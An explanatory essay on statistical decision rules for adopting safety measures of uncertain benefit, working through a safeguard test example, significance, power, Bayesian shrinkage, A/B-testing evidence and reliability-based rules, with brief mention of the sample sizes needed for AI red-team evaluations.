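# Decision rules for adopting safety measures whose effects are uncertain

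## The problem: a safety measure that may do nothing

A safety measure is anything that people adopt to make harm less likely or less severe, such as a road sign, a drug or a filter on an AI system. Most safety measures have drawbacks, and tests often leave their benefit in doubt. A decision rule is a general instruction for deciding from the test results whether to adopt a measure. Statisticians, economists and regulators have proposed several rules, which can lead to different choices from the same evidence.

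Doubt about whether a safety measure works often persists because conclusive experiments are hard to run. In *A learning disability and its cure*, Hauer (1982) complained that the effects of many road-safety measures were still largely unknown after decades of research, and he attributed this mainly to that difficulty.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new safeguard reduces serious incidents on its online service. It randomly assigns 10,000 sessions to run with the safeguard and 10,000 to run without it. There are 40 serious incidents with the safeguard and 52 without it, so the estimated effect is 12 fewer incidents per 10,000 sessions, a reduction of 23 per cent.

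Some or all of that difference may be luck. If incidents are rare and independent of one another, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. The company can therefore take 52 and 40 as estimates of the two variances. The variance of the difference between two independent counts is the sum of their variances, here 92. The square root of 92, about 9.6, is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which gives 12 plus or minus 18.8, or from 6.8 more incidents to 30.8 fewer.

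Each incident costs 5,000 dollars, and the safeguard costs 30,000 dollars per 10,000 sessions. The net benefit of a measure is the value of the harm it prevents minus all its costs. If the safeguard prevents *d* incidents per 10,000 sessions, its net benefit in dollars is 5,000 × *d* − 30,000, which is zero when *d* is 6. Six is the break-even effect, the number of prevented incidents at which the safeguard's benefit equals its cost. The company has to ask whether the safeguard prevents more than six incidents per 10,000 sessions, not just whether it prevents any.

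| True effect (incidents prevented per 10,000 sessions) | P-value of that effect, given the test | Net benefit per 10,000 sessions (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| −6.8 (more incidents) | 0.05 | −64,000 |
| 0 | 0.21 | −30,000 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.00 | +30,000 |
| 24 | 0.21 | +90,000 |
| 30.8 | 0.05 | +124,000 |

The p-value in the middle column measures how well a supposed effect fits the data. It is the probability of a result at least as far from that effect as the one the company observed, if that were the true effect and every other assumption of the calculation held. For an effect of zero the p-value is 0.21, so a useless safeguard would produce a gap of 12 or more, in either direction, in about one test in five. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value for zero effect is 0.05 or less, and the company's p-value is well above that.

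### What the interval means

A confidence interval is a range computed from data by a method that captures the true effect in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95 per cent. The percentage describes how often the method succeeds. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that any single interval either contains the true effect or does not. To give a probability that the safeguard's true effect lies between −6.8 and 30.8, the company would also need a view of which effects were likely before the test began. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that a high proportion of people overstate the certainty that the interval contains the true value, although people who see intervals make fewer mistakes than people who see only significance test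 results.

A more damaging mistake is to read "not significant" as "no effect". Altman and Bland warned doctors against this in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995), and they were still finding it in the same journal when they wrote *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004). The later paper cites a trial of surgically removing children's adenoids to prevent further ear infections. The investigators concluded that the operation was not effective, but their confidence interval was compatible with an absolute reduction in risk of 18 per cent.

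Critics and defenders of significance tests agree that a non-significant result does not prove zero effect. EASE's *Down with dichotomous statistical significance* (2019) records that more than 800 scientists signed a call in *Nature* that year to retire the phrase "statistical significance" and rename confidence intervals "compatibility intervals". *Statistical significance and its critics* defends the tests and rejects that remedy, but accepts that a test may produce a non-significant result because it had little chance of detecting a real effect.

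Some values inside an interval fit the data better than others. Under the usual bell-curve approximation, a true effect of 12 makes the company's result about twice as probable as an effect of zero does, and nearly seven times as probable as an effect at either end of the interval does. An effect of 24, double the estimate, fits exactly as well as no effect. Someone who treats the safeguard as useless because zero lies inside the interval has picked one value from the range and ignored others that fit the data as well or better.

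*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) describes methods for showing that an effect is negligible, including the equivalence test. The researcher chooses a range of effects too small to matter, then checks whether the data confine the effect to that range. Suppose the company counts anything between six more incidents and six fewer as negligible. The usual version of the test requires the 90 per cent interval to lie wholly within that range. The company's 90 per cent interval runs from 3.8 more incidents to 27.8 fewer, so the company can't conclude that the safeguard's effect is negligible, and it can't conclude that the safeguard is effective either.

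These figures all cover only chance error. Greenland and colleagues call confidence intervals "only a best-case measure" of uncertainty, because the calculation assumes that the researchers assigned, measured and reported everything as the model requires. Road accidents can fall sharply even at places where nothing has been changed. Ulf Brüde and Jörgen Larsson followed 2,637 unaltered rural junctions in Sweden and reported the results in *Seminar on Short-term and Area-wide Evaluation of Safety Measures* (1982), the proceedings of a meeting at SWOV, the Dutch road-safety research institute. At 53 of the junctions, police had recorded exactly four accidents each between 1972 and 1975, or 212 in total. The same junctions had 103 between 1976 and 1978, a fall of 43 per cent after adjusting for the shorter period and heavier traffic.

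The cause was regression to the mean. Places with exceptionally high accident counts have usually had bad luck as well as bad design, so their counts tend to fall later even if nothing is changed. A 95 per cent interval around that 43 per cent fall would exclude zero by a wide margin, and an engineer who had put up warning signs at the 53 junctions in 1976 would have credited the signs with the fall. Random assignment protects the company from this error, but not from miscounted incidents or a manager who tries ten safeguards and reports only the best.

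### Why rare harms make small tests inconclusive

The power of a test is the probability that it will give a significant result if the true effect has a certain size. It depends on the size of the true effect relative to the standard error. If the safeguard prevents 12 incidents per 10,000 sessions, a test with 10,000 sessions per group has a power of about 24 per cent. About three out of four such tests would give a non-significant result, as the company's did, even though the safeguard works.

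Researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent power. *The need to reform our assessment of evidence from clinical trials* calls the usual range of 80 to 90 per cent an arbitrary convention. To reach 80 per cent with the usual significance threshold, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 to reach significance plus a margin of 0.84 for chance variation. In the company's test, it is 12 ÷ 9.6, or 1.25 standard errors. The expected difference grows in proportion to the number of sessions, but the standard error grows only with the square root, so their ratio also grows with the square root. The company therefore needs (2.8 ÷ 1.25)², or about 5, times as many sessions, which is roughly 50,000 per group, to detect a reduction from 52 to 40 per 10,000.

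At that size the expected counts are 260 and 200. If those were the actual counts, the p-value for zero effect would be about 0.005, and the interval would run from 3.6 to 20.4 fewer incidents per 10,000 sessions. Pooling five copies of the company's original test, none of them significant by itself, would give the same figures. But the interval would include the break-even effect of 6. If the safeguard really prevents 12 incidents per 10,000 sessions, the company would need about 200,000 sessions per group to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that it prevents more than six, because the difference it has to detect is half as large.

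The rarer the harm, the more sessions the test needs. If incidents were ten times less frequent and the safeguard removed the same proportion of them, the test would need ten times as many sessions. Siem Oppe and Fred Wegman describe the same difficulty in their background paper for the SWOV seminar. They calculate that a 20 per cent fall in accidents is not significant at the 5 per cent level when there are fewer than 80 accidents to start with, and that even a 60 per cent fall is not significant when there are ten or fewer. Residential streets have so few accidents that researchers would usually have to wait years for enough of them.

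Tests of AI models have the same problem. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight widely used sets of test prompts, most of which measure how often a model produces harmful output. To detect a fall in the harm rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent with 80 per cent power, a tester needs 4,670 prompts for each of the two models being compared, but the largest of the eight sets has only 2,100. AdvBench, one of the most cited, has 520 prompts and a power of about 23 per cent. Kaur assumed these harm rates, and the shortfall would be larger at lower ones.

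Kaur also points out that test prompts often come in families of near-copies, so each adds less information than an independent prompt would. The company's data may have the same problem if a few users account for many sessions. With ten sessions per user and a modest correlation of 0.1 between a user's sessions, the variance rises by a factor of 1.9, and the interval widens to a range from 14 more incidents to 38 fewer.

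### Two errors and four rules

Whoever decides on such evidence can make two mistakes, adopting a useless or harmful measure and rejecting a useful one. If the rule is to adopt a measure whenever its benefit is statistically significant, these are called Type I and Type II errors. In the company's case, adopting a safeguard with no effect wastes 30,000 dollars per 10,000 sessions, and rejecting one that prevents 12 incidents forgoes a net benefit of the same amount. But with a significance test on 10,000 sessions per group, the company would adopt a useless safeguard about one time in forty and reject the useful one about three times in four.

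How the two errors compare depends on the stakes. If each incident cost 50,000 dollars, the break-even effect would drop to 0.6 incidents. Adopting a useless safeguard would still waste 30,000 dollars, but rejecting one that prevents 12 incidents would forgo 570,000. The case for adoption is weaker when the measure itself does harm, as with a drug that has severe side effects or a filter that blocks many legitimate requests, because the benefit must outweigh that harm.

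Some researchers base the amount of evidence they require on how serious each kind of error would be. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that studies of how much an AI model helps malicious users do harm should have at least 95 per cent power, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Testing the company's safeguard to that standard would take about 83,000 sessions per group instead of 50,000. Kaur calculates the amount of evidence from how much worse one error is than the other. In one example, a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially considers harm rates of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent equally likely. By Kaur's calculation, this regulator should require 915 independent prompts without a harmful output before approving release. If both rates were ten times lower, the number would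 be 9,204.

A significance test alone doesn't account for these costs. Manski (2019), in *Treatment Choice With Trial Data*, argues that the ideas behind hypothesis tests are remote from choosing a treatment, and Manski and Tetenov (2016), in *Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice*, call statistical power "at most loosely connected" to choosing well. The company needs a rule to turn its interval into a decision, and four such rules have been widely influential.

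The expected-value rule is to adopt a measure if its probability-weighted average net benefit is positive. The reliability-based rule is to adopt it only if the evidence of a benefit meets a set standard of reliability. The precautionary rule is to act against a serious possible harm without waiting for proof that the harm is real or that the remedy works. The minimax-regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same state of the world.

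## Adopt if the expected benefit exceeds the cost

The best-known argument for the expected-value rule comes from health economics. In *The irrelevance of inference*, Claxton (1999) considered how a health service should decide whether to pay for a new treatment when trials leave its benefit in doubt. He argued that it should choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not that option's advantage is statistically significant.

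The argument starts from the fact that a choice is unavoidable. Patients who need treatment tomorrow will get either the new treatment or the old one, so a health service that postpones its decision has chosen the old one for now. Likewise, every session on the company's service runs either with the safeguard or without it. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, a summary of the argument, describes the costs of wrongly rejecting and wrongly adopting as symmetrical, so a dollar lost through preventable harm is as bad as a dollar wasted on a useless measure.

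Expected net benefit also gives the same answer whichever option is current practice, apart from any cost of switching. A manager who instead changes course only on a significant result would keep the safeguard if the company had installed it years ago, because the data don't show with any confidence that the service is better off without it. With the same data, the same manager would refuse to install it if it weren't already there.

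For a measure that costs *c* dollars and prevents *d* incidents, each worth *v* dollars, the formula is:

expected net benefit = *v* × E(*d*) − *c*

E(*d*) is the expected effect, the average of all possible effects weighted by their probabilities. Health economists write expected net benefit as *K*Δ*e* − Δ*c*, where Δ*e* is the average gain in health, Δ*c* is the average extra cost, and *K* is what the health service will pay for one unit of health. Net benefit rises by the same amount with each incident prevented, so only the average of *d* matters. Two measures with the same cost and expected effect therefore lead to the same decision, even if the uncertainty interval for one effect is ten times as wide.

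To calculate E(*d*), the company needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for the effect before it sees the new data. The simplest is a flat prior, which treats every effect as equally likely. With this prior, the probabilities after the test form a bell curve centred on the estimate of 12, with a standard deviation of 9.6. The expected net benefit is 5,000 × 12 − 30,000, or 30,000 dollars per 10,000 sessions, so the company adopts the safeguard. There is a 27 per cent chance that the true effect is below the break-even effect of six and the company loses money.

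That risk matters less to an organisation that makes many such decisions. If the company made ten independent decisions like this one, its chance of losing money overall would be about 2 per cent. A health service makes hundreds of these decisions. Griffin (2010), in *Dealing with uncertainty in the economic evaluation of health care technologies*, accepts that a service following the rule will sometimes fund the wrong treatments, but points out that any other use of the budget would produce less health on average.

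NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service in England, uses this rule. According to *Exploring graphical approaches to assess the impact of an additional trial*, its evaluations base adoption on whether the new treatment has the larger net benefit, not on whether its effect is statistically significant. In *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, an account of its own influence, the University of York credits work by Claxton and his colleagues with shaping the methods guides that NICE issued in 2008 and 2013.

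A similar argument applies to the statistical models that doctors use to predict which patients need treatment. *Decision curve analysis* warns that requiring a statistically significant improvement in net benefit could mean studying millions of patients. During those studies, patients would do worse on average than if doctors used the model with the better central estimate of net benefit.

This form of the rule leaves out the option of waiting. *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011) treats a positive expected net benefit as necessary but not sufficient for approval. If approval would commit money that the health service can't recover, or prevent research that it needs, the service may do better to wait. The benefit of waiting depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning more before deciding.

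### How a prior can reverse the verdict

A flat prior poorly describes what the company knows. It makes preventing 500 incidents per 10,000 sessions as plausible as preventing five, although the service has only about 52 incidents to prevent. If earlier safeguards mostly had small effects, an estimate of 12 from a noisy test is probably partly due to luck, and the company should expect the true effect to be smaller.

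Shrinkage is the adjustment for this. It moves a noisy estimate towards what people expected beforehand, and moves it further the noisier it is. The calculation is simple if the prior is a bell curve, or normal distribution, and so is the error in the estimate. Let the prior have mean *m* and standard deviation *τ*, and let the estimate be *x* with standard error *s*. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, the expected effect after the test is:

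E(*d*) = *m* + (*x* − *m*) × *τ*² ÷ (*τ*² + *s*²)

The last part, *τ*² ÷ (*τ*² + *s*²), is a fraction between zero and one that gets larger as the test becomes more precise compared with the spread of the prior. E(*d*) is close to the estimate when the fraction is near one, and close to the prior mean when it is near zero.

Suppose the company's prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 incidents, so it thinks about 95 per cent of safeguards raise or lower the number of incidents by fewer than ten per 10,000 sessions. The fraction is then 25 ÷ (25 + 92), or 0.21, and the expected effect is 2.6 incidents. The company would expect to lose about 17,000 dollars by adopting the safeguard, so it rejects it. With a standard deviation of 10, the fraction is 0.52 and the expected effect is 6.25, just above break-even, so the company adopts the safeguard for an expected gain of 1,250 dollars.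 The decision changes at a standard deviation of about 9.6, where the prior's standard deviation equals the test's standard error and the estimate therefore shrinks by half, from 12 to the break-even effect of six.

Other changes can reverse the rejection. If earlier safeguards prevented an average of at least 4.4 incidents, and the company centres its prior on that average while keeping the standard deviation of 5, it should adopt this one. It should also adopt if the larger test, with 50,000 sessions per group, gives the same estimate of 12. The standard error is then 4.3, and the expected effect is 6.9 incidents even with a prior centred on zero. On the original evidence, the expected effect of 2.6 incidents is worth about 12,800 dollars, so the company should adopt the safeguard if it costs less than that.

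To see how much the prior matters over many decisions, suppose the company tests a long series of safeguards whose true effects follow a bell curve centered on zero. Each safeguard costs 30,000 dollars per 10,000 sessions and is tested with a standard error of 9.6. The table compares three rules by their average net benefit per safeguard tested, counting each rejected safeguard as zero.

| Rule | If true effects have a standard deviation of 5 | If true effects have a standard deviation of 10 |
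|---|---|---|
| Adopt if the raw estimate exceeds 6 | −4,700 dollars | +3,100 dollars |
| Adopt if the estimate is significantly above zero (over 18.8) | −200 dollars | +3,100 dollars |
| Adopt if the shrunken estimate exceeds 6 | +20 dollars | +4,100 dollars |

If most safeguards have small effects, a company that takes its estimates at face value does much worse than one that uses a significance test. The case against significance tests therefore depends on a realistic prior. If effects vary more, the two rules do equally badly, because a company adopts too many safeguards when it takes estimates at face value and too few when it uses a significance test. A company that shrinks its estimates then earns about a third more than it would under either rule.

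### The optimizer's curse

Shrinkage matters more when someone picks the best of several measures. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased. This happens because an option is more likely to rank first if its value has been overestimated.

Suppose the company tests three safeguards that all do nothing, and each estimate of incidents prevented has a standard error of about 10. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest will average about 8.5 incidents. The company would adopt that safeguard, expecting a net benefit of 12,500 dollars, and would lose 30,000 dollars. If it tested ten useless safeguards, the best would appear to prevent about 15 incidents, more than the safeguard in the worked example.

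The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, because an option that is much better than the others doesn't need luck to rank first. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulated figures because of an error in the original model, but the corrected figures show the same pattern.

People who study online experiments call a closely related problem the winner's curse. A company that launches only features with significant results will overestimate what those features achieve. If a safeguard prevents 12 incidents and the company's test has a standard error of 9.6, the estimate must exceed 18.8 to be significant. Estimates above 18.8 average about 24, twice the true effect. Requiring significance therefore means that a company adopts fewer useless measures, but it makes its estimates of the adopted ones worse. In *Winner's Curse*, Lee and Shen (2018)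 examined this bias at Airbnb and proposed a correction for the estimated total effect of launched features.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods, a practice they call "disciplined skepticism". The statistician Andrew Gelman gives similar advice about Airbnb's problem in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*. A multilevel model estimates how much the true effects vary across experiments and shrinks each result accordingly. *Overcoming the winner’s curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon, shows formally that when the distributions are normal and the prior is correct, the shrunken estimates for launched features are right on average, even though the company launched those features because their estimates were high.

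Shrinkage can also change which measure looks best. Suppose one safeguard has an estimated effect of 12 from the original test, and another has an estimated effect of 9 from a test with 50,000 sessions per group. With a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 10, the first estimate shrinks to 6.25 and the second to 7.6, so the company should prefer the second safeguard even though its raw estimate is lower.

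### Evidence from online experiments

Internet companies have run enough experiments to estimate a realistic prior, at least for their own products. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analysed nearly 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. The average Bing test had about 19 million users. The main outcome was the success rate, the proportion of searches in which users found what they were looking for.

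Most of the changes had almost no effect. The average estimated improvement in the success rate was 0.001 per cent, and the average standard error was 0.029 per cent. But one change had an estimated improvement of 1.5 per cent. Practitioners valued a gain of 1 per cent at hundreds of millions of dollars. The distribution has fat tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. *The inequality of A/B testing* cites the version of the study published in 2020, which found that the top 2 per cent of ideas produced 74.8 per cent of the historical gains.

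A normal prior shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, but with a fat-tailed prior the proportion should depend on the size of the estimate. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) used a fat-tailed prior close to the one it had estimated from Bing data. Small and medium-sized estimates shrank severely, including some that were barely statistically significant, because most ideas have little effect and these results were probably luck. Very large estimates hardly shrank, because a real breakthrough was a more likely explanation than an enormous chance error.

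They then worked out how strong a result should be before Bing adopts a change:

| Cost of the change, as an equivalent loss in quality | Adopt if the estimate exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 standard errors |
| 0.01 per cent | 2.39 standard errors |
| 0.05 per cent | 3.61 standard errors |

The usual significance test requires an estimated benefit of at least 1.96 standard errors, whatever the measure costs. The expected-value rule is far more lenient when a measure is free, but even a small cost makes it stricter, so the rule does not generally favor weakly supported measures.

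If the effects of safeguards, relative to the precision of the tests, were distributed like those of Bing's features, the company should reject its safeguard. In the Bing calculation, a cost of 0.01 per cent, or 0.45 standard errors, requires an estimate at least 2.39 standard errors above zero. The safeguard's cost is higher relative to its standard error, at six incidents or 0.63 standard errors, and its estimate is only 1.25 standard errors above zero.

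Tripuraneni, Madeka and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion using randomised trials in Amazon's supply chain. They compared policies for deciding which changes to roll out, found the customary significance threshold of 0.05 "far from optimal", and recommended that the company set its threshold from its own data.

Applying these results to safety measures calls for caution. Faulty experiments can produce a few huge estimates and make a distribution look fat-tailed when it isn't, although Azevedo and colleagues discarded tests that showed signs of faults. They also warn against extrapolating from Bing to newer products or to other settings such as anti-poverty programmes. Engineers had already made most of the easy improvements to Bing, whereas a company installing its first safeguard may still have large gains to make.

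### Are priors arbitrary?

Two managers at the company could read the same test results and reach opposite decisions because their priors have different standard deviations, 5 and 10. The test results don't show which manager is right, and a manager who already wants the safeguard can choose the wider prior. Critics of Bayesian methods see this as a reason to keep priors out of public decisions.

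A company with records of past tests can estimate the prior from them. Statisticians call this method empirical Bayes, and Azevedo and colleagues recommend it. The variance of past estimates is the variance of the true effects plus the variance due to chance, so the company can subtract the variance due to chance to find the variance of the true effects. If earlier tests had a standard error of 9.6 and their estimates had a standard deviation of 13.9, the true effects had a standard deviation of about 10. With the same standard error, if the estimates had a standard deviation of 10.8, the true effects had a standard deviation of about 5.

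Those two figures, 13.9 and 10.8, are close but lead to opposite decisions. With only 20 past tests, the standard error of the observed spread would be about 2, so the company could hardly tell them apart, though it could with several hundred tests. The past measures must also resemble the new one. If engineers have good reasons to think a particular safeguard is unusually promising, the average record of earlier safeguards is too pessimistic.

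If there are no relevant records, the company can ask experts for their estimates, as health economists do when they lack data. It can also publish the point at which its decision would change. The two managers then only have to agree on whether the standard deviation is above or below 9.6, not on a whole distribution. A manager who refuses to choose a prior and takes the estimate at face value is acting as if the prior were flat, and a flat prior is harder to defend than either of theirs. The objection still holds for a new kind of measure, on which experts disagree and for which the plausible priors lie on both sides of the point where the decision changes.

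### Tiny chances of huge stakes

Under this rule, a large enough possible benefit can outweigh any cost, even if its probability is tiny. In his 2011 essay *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised donors who multiply an enormous benefit by a guessed probability and give to whichever cause has the largest product. He proposed shrinking estimates toward a prior expectation, with rougher estimates shrunk more, because the highest estimates tend to be the roughest.

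Suppose a donor's prior for the number of lives a grant will save is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10, and the standard error of each estimate equals the estimate. By the normal formula, an estimate of 10 lives shrinks to 5, an estimate of 100 to about 1, and an estimate of 1,000 to 0.1. Beyond a certain point, a larger estimate therefore lowers the number of lives the donor should expect the grant to save.

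This result depends on the prior having thin tails. If it has fat tails, as Bing's does, the expected benefit falls much more slowly as the claims grow, and with fat enough tails it doesn't fall at all. Shrinkage also doesn't help when the small probability is well founded. A measure with a one-in-a-million chance of averting a loss of a trillion dollars has an expected benefit of a million dollars. A decision-maker following the expected-value rule would adopt it at a cost of 30,000 dollars, although the money would almost certainly achieve nothing. If the chance were one in a hundred million, the expected benefit would be 10,000 dollars and the decision-maker would reject it. No feasible experiment could distinguish those two probabilities. The losses also wouldn't average out over ten or even a thousand such decisions.

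Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain threshold, or put a ceiling on how much any outcome can count. But in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas find that every theory has at least one of three serious drawbacks. It may tell people to give up a certain and very large good for a minute chance of a greater one. It may sometimes let them turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight increase in risk. Or it may rank options inconsistently, so that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C. Unease about tiny probabilities is therefore not enough to discredit the expected-value rule.

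The objection matters for measures against catastrophes, where most of the expected benefit may come from preventing an event that has never happened and whose probability nobody can estimate even to within a factor of ten. It doesn't affect the company's decision, because the safeguard can prevent at most about 52 incidents per 10,000 sessions, worth $260,000, and the probabilities involved are large enough to measure in a test.

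### Who bears the loss

An average can also hide the fact that a measure helps some people and harms others. Suppose a tenth of the company's users write in a minority language that the safeguard handles badly. The safeguard increases incidents among these users from 5 to 8 and reduces incidents among the other users from 47 to 32. The total still falls from 52 to 40, and with a flat prior the expected net benefit is still 30,000 dollars.

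The company can answer this objection by giving more weight to incidents among users whom the safeguard puts at greater risk, since the expected-value rule doesn't require it to value every incident equally. Griffin notes that any economic evaluation rests on value judgements about which benefits and costs to count, and asks analysts to make these explicit. Preventing 15 incidents among the majority is worth 75,000 dollars and the safeguard costs 30,000, so the three extra incidents would have to count for more than 15,000 dollars each, three times the usual value, to reverse the decision. A weaker reply, from economics, is that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, which is little comfort to the losers if the company never pays them.

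Weights help only if the company knows who is being harmed, and a test too small to establish the overall effect provides even less evidence about a minority of users. The difference between 5 and 8 incidents has a standard error of about 3.6, so it could easily be due to chance. The company would need a much larger test of those users, or an argument based on how the safeguard works, to know whether it was protecting most customers while harming the rest.

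## Adopt only on reliable evidence

A company that follows the expected-value rule will act on weak evidence whenever the average looks favourable. The reliability-based rule prevents this by setting a minimum standard of evidence, such as a level of statistical significance, a grade for study quality, or a degree of confidence in the probabilities.

### The significance test

The company's safeguard fails a significance test because its p-value is 0.21 and its estimated effect of 12 is below the 18.8 that the test requires.

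This threshold does not depend on the cost of the safeguard or of an incident. The company would reject the safeguard even if it were free, or if each incident cost ten times as much. It would also adopt a safeguard that cost 150,000 dollars and was estimated to prevent 19 incidents, although it would have to prevent 30 to pay for itself. *Beyond statistical inference* (2006) makes the same objection to significance tests in science, under which a result's value depends only on whether the effect would replicate, not on its size.

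The company could account for the cost by testing whether the effect exceeds six instead of zero, but the estimate would then have to exceed 24.8. The test would still treat the two errors very unequally. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, calculated how much worse wrongful adoption must be than wrongful rejection for the usual thresholds to minimise the worst expected loss. For a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit, the 5 per cent level is right if any wrongful adoption is 19 times as bad as any wrongful rejection. If errors count in proportion to their size, the ratio rises to 102, and someone who thinks wrongful adoptions are three times as bad should use a level of about 34 per cent. The company has no reason to give wrongful adoptions even three times the weight, because the two errors in its example are equally costly.

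### Grades of evidence

A badly designed study can easily produce a statistically significant result, as an engineer's study of warning signs at the 53 Swedish junctions would have done. Grading systems are meant to catch this kind of mistake.

Many medical guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel then lowers the grade if the studies are biased, contradict one another, are imprecise, or concern a different population or treatment, or if less favourable studies seem to have gone unpublished. It can raise the grade of observational evidence if, for example, the effect is very large. Road-safety engineers have a similar system in the Crash Modification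 Factors Clearinghouse, an American database that rates estimates of a measure's effect on crashes from one to five stars according to the quality of the study.

The engineer's result would get a low grade because the study had no comparison group. The company's test would start at high because it was randomised, but a panel would lower the grade for imprecision, since the interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and some harm. The panel would have to judge whether to lower it to moderate or to low.

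Grades of evidence become a decision rule only when someone sets a minimum grade for adopting a measure. GRADE panels can recommend a treatment on low-certainty evidence, for instance when patients would otherwise die. A fixed minimum is hardest to meet for measures that nobody can test in a randomised trial. A measure against a catastrophe that has never happened would probably get a low grade, however effective the measure was.

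### Acting only on reliable probabilities

Philosophers have applied the idea of reliability to probabilities themselves. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, describes a doctor who thinks two patients each have a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. All the tests support that figure for the first patient, but the evidence for the second is contradictory and two-thirds is only a best guess. The expected-value rule requires the doctor to recommend the same treatment to both, but Hill thinks it is reasonable to be more cautious with the second.

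Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982), in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, proposed a procedure for such cases. The decision-maker ranks all the probability distributions that might be correct by their reliability, meaning how well the available information supports them, and discards those below a chosen minimum. The decision-maker then calculates each option's expected utility under every remaining distribution and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

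In the worked example, each possible true effect gives a set of probabilities of an incident, and the effect's p-value is one natural measure of reliability. If the company keeps only effects with p-values above a certain level, the remaining effects form a central interval around the estimate of 12. The lowest expected net benefit is then at the bottom of that interval, and not adopting the safeguard has a net benefit of zero.

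| Coverage of the interval | Lowest effect in the interval (incidents prevented) | Lowest expected net benefit (dollars) | Adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 7.0 | +4,900 | Yes |
| 47 per cent | 6.0 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 50 per cent | 5.5 | −2,300 | No |
| 80 per cent | −0.3 | −31,500 | No |
| 95 per cent | −6.8 | −64,000 | No |

The safeguard passes only if the bottom of the interval is above the break-even effect of six incidents. The break-even effect is 0.63 standard errors below the estimate of 12. An interval that extends that far to either side of the estimate has a coverage of about 47 per cent, so a company that wants higher coverage must reject the safeguard. If a test with 50,000 sessions per group gave the same estimate, the safeguard would pass at any coverage up to about 84 per cent.

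### Raising the standard with the stakes

Gärdenfors and Sahlin gave no formal account of how the required reliability should depend on the decision, but Hill does. The decision-maker forms a series of sets of probability distributions, each inside the next. The larger the set throughout which a statement holds, such as "the safeguard prevents at least one incident", the more confidence the decision-maker has in it. Hill's "cautiousness coefficient" assigns each decision to one of the sets, with larger sets for higher stakes. In one version of the rule, the decision-maker then compares the options by their lowest expected utility within that set, as in the table.

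Suppose the company accepts a 40 per cent interval for a decision about 10,000 sessions, but wants a 95 per cent interval for one about 10 million sessions, on which the safeguard would cost 30 million dollars. It could then use the same evidence to adopt the safeguard for the first group and reject it for the second.

In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, Hill (2025) aims to separate facts from values. Scientists would say how confident they are in each statement, and policymakers would decide how much confidence a decision requires. Climate scientists already report their findings in a similar way. Hill cites an assessment of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The scientists had high confidence that the warming was likely to be between 2.5 and 4 degrees, but only medium confidence that it was very likely to be below 5. A planner who required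 high confidence for an expensive flood defence could not rely on warming staying below 5 degrees.

A traditional argument for the expected-value rule is that people whose beliefs don't follow the laws of probability can end up accepting a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Hill replies that people who follow his rule are immune too. They merely refuse to name one price at which they would both buy and sell a bet, or to keep the same odds at all stakes. For example, someone might know only that an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black and 20 white ones. Hill sees nothing irrational in that person paying at most $100,000 for a bet that wins $1 million if the next ball is black, but refusing to sell the same bet for less than $800,000.

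Requiring more confidence when the stakes are higher can lead a company to reject a safeguard because the harm it might prevent is more serious. If each incident cost 50,000 dollars instead of 5,000, the break-even effect would fall to 0.6 and the safeguard would pass at any coverage up to about 77 per cent. But if the company responded to the higher stakes by requiring a 95 per cent interval instead of a 40 per cent one, it would reject the safeguard. It would be demanding more confidence before acting without considering how confident it is that going without the safeguard is acceptable.

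### Keeping out useless measures

A fixed significance threshold limits how often a company adopts useless safeguards, whatever its managers believe. Suppose the company tests 100 safeguards, of which 90 do nothing and ten each prevent 12 incidents per 10,000 sessions. If it adopts every safeguard estimated to prevent more than six, it will adopt about 24 useless ones and seven useful ones, and lose about 500,000 dollars per 10,000 sessions. With a significance test, it will adopt between two and three of each kind and roughly break even.

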